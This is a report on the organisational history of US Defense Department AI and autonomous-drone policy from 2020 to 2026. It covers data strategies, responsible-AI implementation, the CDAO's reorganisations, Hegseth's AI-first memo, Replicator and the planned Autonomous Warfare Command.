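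Deputy Secretary David Norquist focused on data and had no prominent part in the principles. In the same month, he met industry experts on data analysis and called better use of data "the core of what we need to do", according to DefenceTalk's *DoD Moves to Use Data More Effectively in Decision-Making* (2020). The Department of Defense's chief data officer told the department's news service that a small team met Norquist a couple of times a week to discuss which data it had opened up and which decisions the data could inform.

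Norquist signed the foreword to the 2020 data strategy, which the Department of Defense's *Executive Summary* condenses into eight principles and seven goals. AI models learn from labelled examples, so the department must be able to find and share its data to train them. The strategy predicted that training data and the models built from them would become the Pentagon's most valuable digital assets, and warned that rivals would gain if these assets were compromised. It told officials to share data by default and repeated Esper's commitment to ethics. It also made compliance with data policy a condition for continued funding and for permission to run a system on the department's networks.

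In May 2021, Kathleen Hicks ordered the services to keep catalogues of their data. Her order evidently did not settle the matter, because in January 2026 Pete Hegseth gave the services 30 days to hand the catalogues over.

### Hicks turns the principles into tasks

In a memo of 26 May 2021, published by the Department of Defense (2021), Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and divided the work of applying them into six areas:

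- governance and oversight;
- the trust of the troops who use the systems, through training, testing and real-time monitoring;
- tools and guidance for the whole life of an AI product;
- the formal requirements that new systems must meet;
- cooperation with allies, universities and companies;
- a workforce that understands responsible AI.

She told the JAIC to run a working council of colonels and civilians of similar rank from across the department. Offices had 14 days to name their members, and the council had 150 days, until 23 October, to finish an implementation plan.

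Hicks signed the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022, about eight months late. It divided the six areas into 64 tasks and gave each task a lead office and an estimated completion date. One task led to a toolkit, released in November 2023, that takes a project team through questions about risk at each stage from design to retirement. The pathway made each lead office answerable for its unfinished tasks but did not give it the power to halt another office's project.

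Meanwhile, Hicks had replaced the JAIC. In December 2021 she ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which began work in February 2022. It brought together four organisations:

- the JAIC;
- the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists who fix urgent problems;
- the office of the chief data officer;
- Advana, a platform that pulls data from the department's many business systems into one place.

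The new chief reported directly to Hicks, who later said she wanted an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). On paper, the CDAO was the strongest central AI office the department had had, with powers over policy, research and buying that the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries.

### The 2023 strategy and Task Force Lima

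In November 2023, Hicks released the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which replaced Patrick Shanahan's 2018 AI strategy and Norquist's data strategy. By Hicks's account, the 2018 strategy had stressed central infrastructure for developing AI because few ready-made tools existed. Industry had since produced many more, so the services could now buy or adapt them without waiting for a central office. Each service or agency had 60 days to name an office to carry out the new strategy and could organise the work as it liked. The main exception was platforms for developing AI, some of which the department still wanted to centralise because few people could build safe systems.

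The 2023 strategy presents the department's needs as a pyramid, with good data at the bottom, analysis in the middle and responsible AI at the top. The department would manage technical vulnerabilities "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment", releasing software in small steps and correcting it as users reported problems. This suits a budget dashboard, where the first error wastes an afternoon, much better than targeting software, where the first error may kill someone. The strategy requires "rigorous testing" before wide use, but it does not distinguish systems whose errors can safely be fixed after release from those whose errors can't.

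Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were an early test of the principles. On 10 August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO through the memo *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The task force gathered proposals from across the department and other federal agencies through an online portal. Its leader, Navy Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo, told the CDAO that it would set priorities, cut duplication and provide shared technical support.

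By November the task force had found more than 180 possible uses. Hicks gave debugging software, assessing battle damage and summarising documents as examples, all with human oversight. But she said most commercial systems built on language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. This is the clearest public case of a deputy using the principles to hold back a technology. Her assessment was fair for the models of 2023, which often invented facts and sources, but it is weak evidence about those of 2026.

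Task Force Lima produced a list of uses and a set of recommendations, and left the fielding of systems to others. Its final summary, which the CDAO (2024) published in December, recommended closing the task force and dividing its remaining work among permanent offices. The summary also identified computing power, including capacity for classified work, as especially important for wider use of AI. A successor, described in the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, began pilots in the areas the task force had identified.

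The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found similar gaps between plans and delivery. In 2022 it reported that the department's AI strategies did not fully describe the resources they needed and that the department's inventory of AI projects was incomplete. In June 2023 it found that there was no department-wide guidance for buying AI. That December it found that the department had not fully defined its AI workforce, and so could not say how many AI workers it had or needed. The audits did not measure how well any AI system worked, but without a full list of its projects, the department probably could not have checked them all against its five ethical principles.

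### Feinberg moves the office

On 14 August 2025 Feinberg moved the CDAO from his own supervision to that of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's office gained "authority, direction, and control" over it, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*. Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to produce an AI strategy, three months to propose changes to the CDAO's charter, and 120 days to recommend what should happen to Advana and Maven Smart System.

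Officials argued that the move would make one person responsible for AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. A defence official promised that it would add no layers of review. Critics quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) were unconvinced. Jack Shanahan, by then retired, said troops would conclude that AI was not a priority. Michael Horowitz, who had led the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, thought the result would depend on whether the services had already adopted AI widely enough to manage without a powerful central office.

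The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion" and noted that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, had also once reported to the research under secretary. Senior officials reportedly felt that this arrangement "impeded its influence", and Congress later required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. Hegseth has since tied the unit to Michael's office again. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes it as "operationally aligned" under Michael.

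The prediction that AI would lose priority has not come true, since use of Maven Smart System surged in 2026 and Feinberg now receives monthly reports on AI projects. Hegseth issued the strategy that established these reports and gave Michael a good deal of power.

### Hegseth's January 2026 strategy

The strategy memo from the Department of War (2026) carries the date 9 January, nearly three months after the deadline Feinberg had given Michael. Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and began with seven "Pace-Setting Projects":

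1. Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies compete to find new ways of fighting with and against AI.
2. Agent Network, which develops AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps themselves) for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.
3. Ender's Foundry, for faster simulations.
4. Open Arsenal, which aims to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into new weapons "in hours not years".
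5. Project Grant, which is supposed to make deterrence more "dynamic". Hegseth's one-sentence description does not explain how.
6. GenAI.mil, which offers leading commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.
7. Enterprise Agents, for office work.

Each project has a single leader, who must show progress to Feinberg and Michael every month. The first demonstrations by users were due by 9 July. An office that refuses to give the CDAO data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, and Michael can take the dispute to Feinberg. Feinberg's documented role is therefore to review progress and settle disputes under a strategy he did not issue.

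Hegseth wanted the monthly reports to focus on how fast the projects deploy and improve their systems. He also asked for measures of use and effect on missions, but not for a count of errors. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which could mean agreement among Pentagon offices or, as AI researchers use the word, whether a system does what people intend. Moving slowly is risky if an enemy moves faster, but Hegseth stated his claim as a rule for all military AI, and the balance of risks must differ between a program that drafts emails and one that recommends targets.

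He also told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". Read literally, the waiver power could extend to the senior review of autonomous weapons, which is required by department policy, though Hegseth did not mention it. Michael now oversees both the office that supplies AI and the board that can waive rules for it. As research under secretary, he also helps decide which autonomous weapons may enter development. This concentration of power is a better reason for concern than the CDAO's lower rank.

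The section on responsible AI in Hegseth's memo is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth did not repeal or name the five principles, so they remain in place. He banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memo, so the new orders override the principles wherever the two conflict.

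The principle that AI be reliable, which requires testing within defined uses throughout a system's life, is likely to conflict with Hegseth's demand that the newest models be in service within 30 days of their public release. For simple office tasks, the CDAO could meet both demands with a good automated test suite. But for planning strikes, a month is very little time to find out how a new model fails. Trump's June memorandum gives testers some support because it requires systems to be controllable.

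Hegseth also gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Under these terms, a supplier can't forbid a military use that the law allows, which rules out limits like those behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The argument for these terms is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. But few laws deal specifically with military AI, so many of the remaining limits are policies that the department can rewrite or waive.

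### The Super Intelligence Office

The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 because Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) that the department had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". The office's programmes and contracts continue as before.

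Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and that some experts called the new name more aspirational than accurate. The order does not change existing laws on AI.

The new website gives the public less information about who is in charge. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that it lists only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directs the Maven Smart System programme and that several other senior posts are empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who runs Maven now. A chart that the CDAO (2025) published in February 2025 showed a unit for responsible AI, but the new website does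 not show whether that unit still exists.

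## Buying autonomous drones in quantity: Hicks's Replicator and Feinberg's drone programmes

In August 2023, a few months before she released her AI strategy, Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to buy autonomous drones far faster than the Pentagon's usual pace. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* quotes her as saying it would help the United States overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass. More ships. More missiles. More people." Robert Work's Third Offset Strategy had sought a lead through smarter weapons, and Hicks wanted them to be cheap and numerous as well.

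She aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in several domains, such as air, land and sea, within 18 to 24 months. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. The Department of War's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) summarises a second speech, in which she imagined solar-powered sensor pods at sea, ground robots scouting ahead of troops, and satellites too numerous for an enemy to destroy. She later defined the deadline as the end of August 2025, according to Air University.

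The fullest public account of Replicator is *Move Fast and Scale*, published in June 2026 by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter. They are defending their own work, but they are frank about the obstacles. The Pentagon plans its budgets about two years ahead. When Congress is late with a new budget, it passes a continuing resolution, which largely limits spending to the previous amounts and purposes. Since 2011 the department had spent nearly five years in total under such resolutions. As a result, many good prototypes never reached mass production. American industry was also weak in small drones, because the Chinese company DJI dominated the commercial market and the supply of many of its components.

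The armed services had their own doubts about drones. After more than a decade of development, a Navy drone meant for surveillance and strike missions from aircraft carriers had become a refuelling tanker. Many observers blamed resistance within the Navy, though Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the decision may have been right.

### Who is responsible for a swarm

In the second speech, Hicks gave her assurance about human responsibility for the use of force, as The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* reported. She also said many of the new systems would do jobs other than attack. The advocacy group Public Citizen replied in its *ADA2 Killer Robots Letter* that autonomous weapons are inherently dehumanising, whoever is "ultimately" responsible for them. It added that swarms carry extra risk because nobody can predict how networked autonomous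 systems will behave.

Her assurance does little to address the point about swarms, because one officer could hardly follow each of fifty drones. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that experts expected faster computing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles. However, Replicator did not change the rules on senior review.

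### How Replicator worked

The idea took shape in June 2023, when Hicks's adviser Joy Shanaberger suggested that senior leaders make one big bet on a single kind of equipment. The small team that planned it called it "The Thing". To keep anyone from watering it down, Hicks had the department's leaders agree to a new steering group's charter, which mentioned neither drones nor the name Replicator. The service secretaries' offices received the full speech the evening before she gave it.

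Hicks created no new office and no program of record. The work went roughly as follows:

1. The combatant commands, above all Indo-Pacific Command, described what they needed, and the armed services nominated systems that might meet those needs.
2. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) coordinated the work. Staff there and elsewhere in the department matched the nominations to the needs and estimated how many systems manufacturers could build, and at what price.
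3. The Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which Hicks chaired with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, met every quarter to settle disputes and remove obstacles. DIU's director, Doug Beck, ran a monthly working group beneath it. Hicks approved the final choices.
4. The services bought the systems through their own programme offices.

The time savings came mainly from doing these steps together. Normally one office confirms that a weapon meets a military need and then passes a memo to the next office. For Replicator, the officials settled the matter immediately on a secure call. The steering group first met in late September 2023, and Hicks approved the first batch of systems in December. She and Sherman say this process usually takes one to two years. The first deliveries followed in spring 2024.

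Finding the money was harder. The department had already submitted its fiscal year 2024 budget, so Hicks had little choice but to promise not to ask for new funds that year. In July 2023 Senate appropriators had also rejected letting the department start new programmes freely between budgets. They were more open to individual transfers, known as reprogramming, if the services stayed in charge. In early 2024 the department therefore proposed to take money from accounts it was spending slowly. Congress cancelled that funding and provided the money for Replicator in the 2024 defence appropriations law, which it passed six months late.

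Congress publicly acknowledged only "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator. Hicks and Sherman say the real figure was higher, and that naming the budget lines would have shown China which drones the Pentagon was buying. In March 2024 Hicks put the total cost at about $1 billion, split roughly equally over two years. She also described it as about 0.5 per cent of the defence budget, but $500 million a year is closer to 0.06 per cent of a budget of more than $800 billion.

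The secrecy caused trouble with industry, since companies didn't know what the Pentagon would buy or how much it could spend. One executive dismissed Replicator as "baseless PR spin". Hicks and Sherman concede that giving the overall cost earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

### The drones and their software

The systems included loitering munitions, quadcopters, undersea vehicles and the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, which resembles a small cruise missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Final Speech, Hicks Touts Work to Thwart China’s A2/AD Strategy*. Hicks approved a second batch in summer 2024. This time, offices generally had to find the money for any drone they proposed, which discouraged them from nominating equipment they did not really want. By November the department had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to over 30, three-quarters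 of them from outside the traditional defence industry.

The second batch also included software to let different drones work together. If twenty drones from three manufacturers are searching a strait for enemy ships and jamming cuts off five of them, the others have to detect the loss, cover their area and avoid all attacking the same ship. This requires radio links that survive jamming, a common way to share information and a program that divides up the work. Without such software, each type of drone needs its own operators and controls, and much of the benefit of having thousands is lost.

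Replicator 2, which Secretary Lloyd Austin chose in September 2024, turned to defending the most important bases and concentrations of troops against small drones. Austin had commanded troops in Iraq, where cheap roadside bombs killed and maimed many of them. Small drones now posed a similar threat to American forces in the Middle East, and had also appeared over military bases at home. In August 2025 Pete Hegseth moved the programme's resources to a new counter-drone organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase the following January.

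### Hundreds by the deadline

By the end of August 2025 Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems, far fewer than Hicks had promised. Current and former officials gave that estimate to DefenseScoop (2025), and the Congressional Research Service reached the same conclusion, according to the radio station WTMA (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified.

*Wall Street Journal* reporting, as summarised by Responsible Statecraft, suggests several reasons. Some systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in the numbers required. Some were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones. The work passed from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organisation within Special Operations Command.

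T.S. Allen, who had directed the first round of Replicator until a few months before the deadline, nevertheless declared "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). The case for this rests on the thousands more drones that MeriTalk reported the department had on contract. But Hicks had promised to field thousands, and troops can't use drones that are still on order. Hicks and Sherman say that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025, and that they don't know whether it met the deadline. They suggest that it may have reached the target since. If so, it was late but not a failure, though outsiders can't check whether it reached the target while the count is secret.

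Its defenders also argue that Replicator mattered more as a demonstration of how to buy weapons quickly. Their case is reasonable for selection, since Hicks approved the first batch within four months of announcing the project, but much weaker for production. Choosing quickly may have caused some of the delays, if officials picked systems that were not ready to build. The method also depended on weekly reports to the deputy secretary, who can give that much attention to only a few projects.

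In 2025 Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides", but in June 2026 he wrote that the United States had "been slow to field these capabilities at scale". According to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), the department now says that his own programme, Drone Dominance, has delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran. Hicks and Sherman believe that Replicator laid the foundation for the later drone programmes. It probably helped, but the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East gave the Pentagon strong reasons to buy drones anyway.

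### One manager under Feinberg

Hicks had tried to make many offices work together. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth signed a memo, which the department released on 1 July, putting a single official in charge. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) makes this official, the portfolio manager, the "single joint integrator" for drones, reporting directly to Feinberg. DAWG and Task Force 401 came under the manager's direction, but their staff stayed where they were.

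The manager's authority has limits, as Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* explained:

| Area | Under the manager | Left out or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Drones of up to about 600 kg | Larger aircraft, including the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will fly alongside crewed fighters |
| Sea surface | Most uncrewed vessels | The Navy's medium-sized vessel |
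| Underwater | Uncrewed vessels | Shared with the manager for submarines |
| Land | Uncrewed ground vehicles | None named |
| Software | Autonomy, AI and swarming | None named |
| Defence against drones | Systems against all kinds of drone | None named |

Existing programmes large enough to count as major defence acquisitions also remain outside the manager's remit, and the manager has no say in how commanders use drones in operations.

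Within these limits, the manager is far more powerful than DIU was under Replicator. The manager can tell the services how to run their drone programmes and change their budget proposals, and Feinberg settles any disputes. The manager also sets technical standards, which could help different drones work together. Feinberg chairs a board that includes the service secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and receives monthly progress reports.

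Central control should prevent the services from buying incompatible drones or neglecting drones in favour of crewed aircraft and ships. But it could also give them little reason to develop their own expertise. Hicks and Sherman worried about this when they designed Replicator. They thought earlier task forces run from the centre had met urgent needs but changed little in the services' buying offices. The services have also kept their own arrangements. In August the Navy created a separate manager for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026).

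A more serious concern is that the manager responsible for getting drones to troops quickly also sets their safety standards, oversees their operational testing and decides when they are ready for mass production. The manager can halt the fielding of any system, to the extent the law allows, but would have to admit a delay to do so. Hegseth did not mention senior review in the memo, so that review still applies to autonomous weapons in the manager's portfolio. The under secretary for policy remains in charge of the rules on autonomy but must now coordinate any changes with the manager.

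### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a much larger reorganisation, a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, led by a four-star officer (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

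*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". Combatant commands normally fight with forces that the services have trained and equipped. The main exception is Special Operations Command, which can also develop and buy its own equipment. Hegseth wants a similar arrangement for drones, so that operators can work directly with engineers and change the designs quickly. He said the lesson from Ukraine was the ability to adapt, not the superiority of any one drone.

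A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave as director of DIU, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed systems. Bonnie Evangelista, who helped found a Pentagon marketplace for commercial AI, is to lead drone buying for the manager's office (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*).

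In a memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, West and Strasiser set these deadlines:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the joint force and tell the services to create careers in robotics;
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's proposed powers;
- 7 January 2027: nominate the first permanent commander;
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability.

The last date depends heavily on Congress, which would have to authorise the new command. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. That might let the command start work, but he can't give it money that Congress hasn't provided. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) expected all the initiatives Hegseth had announced to take a long time.

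It is also unclear how much of this Feinberg will control. Hegseth put West and Strasiser in charge of the drone manager's office and told the office to lead Project Agincourt. Under the June memo, the head of the office reports to Feinberg, but West and Strasiser report directly to Hegseth on the project. They can therefore plan the new command without going through Feinberg, who was supposed to supervise the Pentagon's drone programmes.
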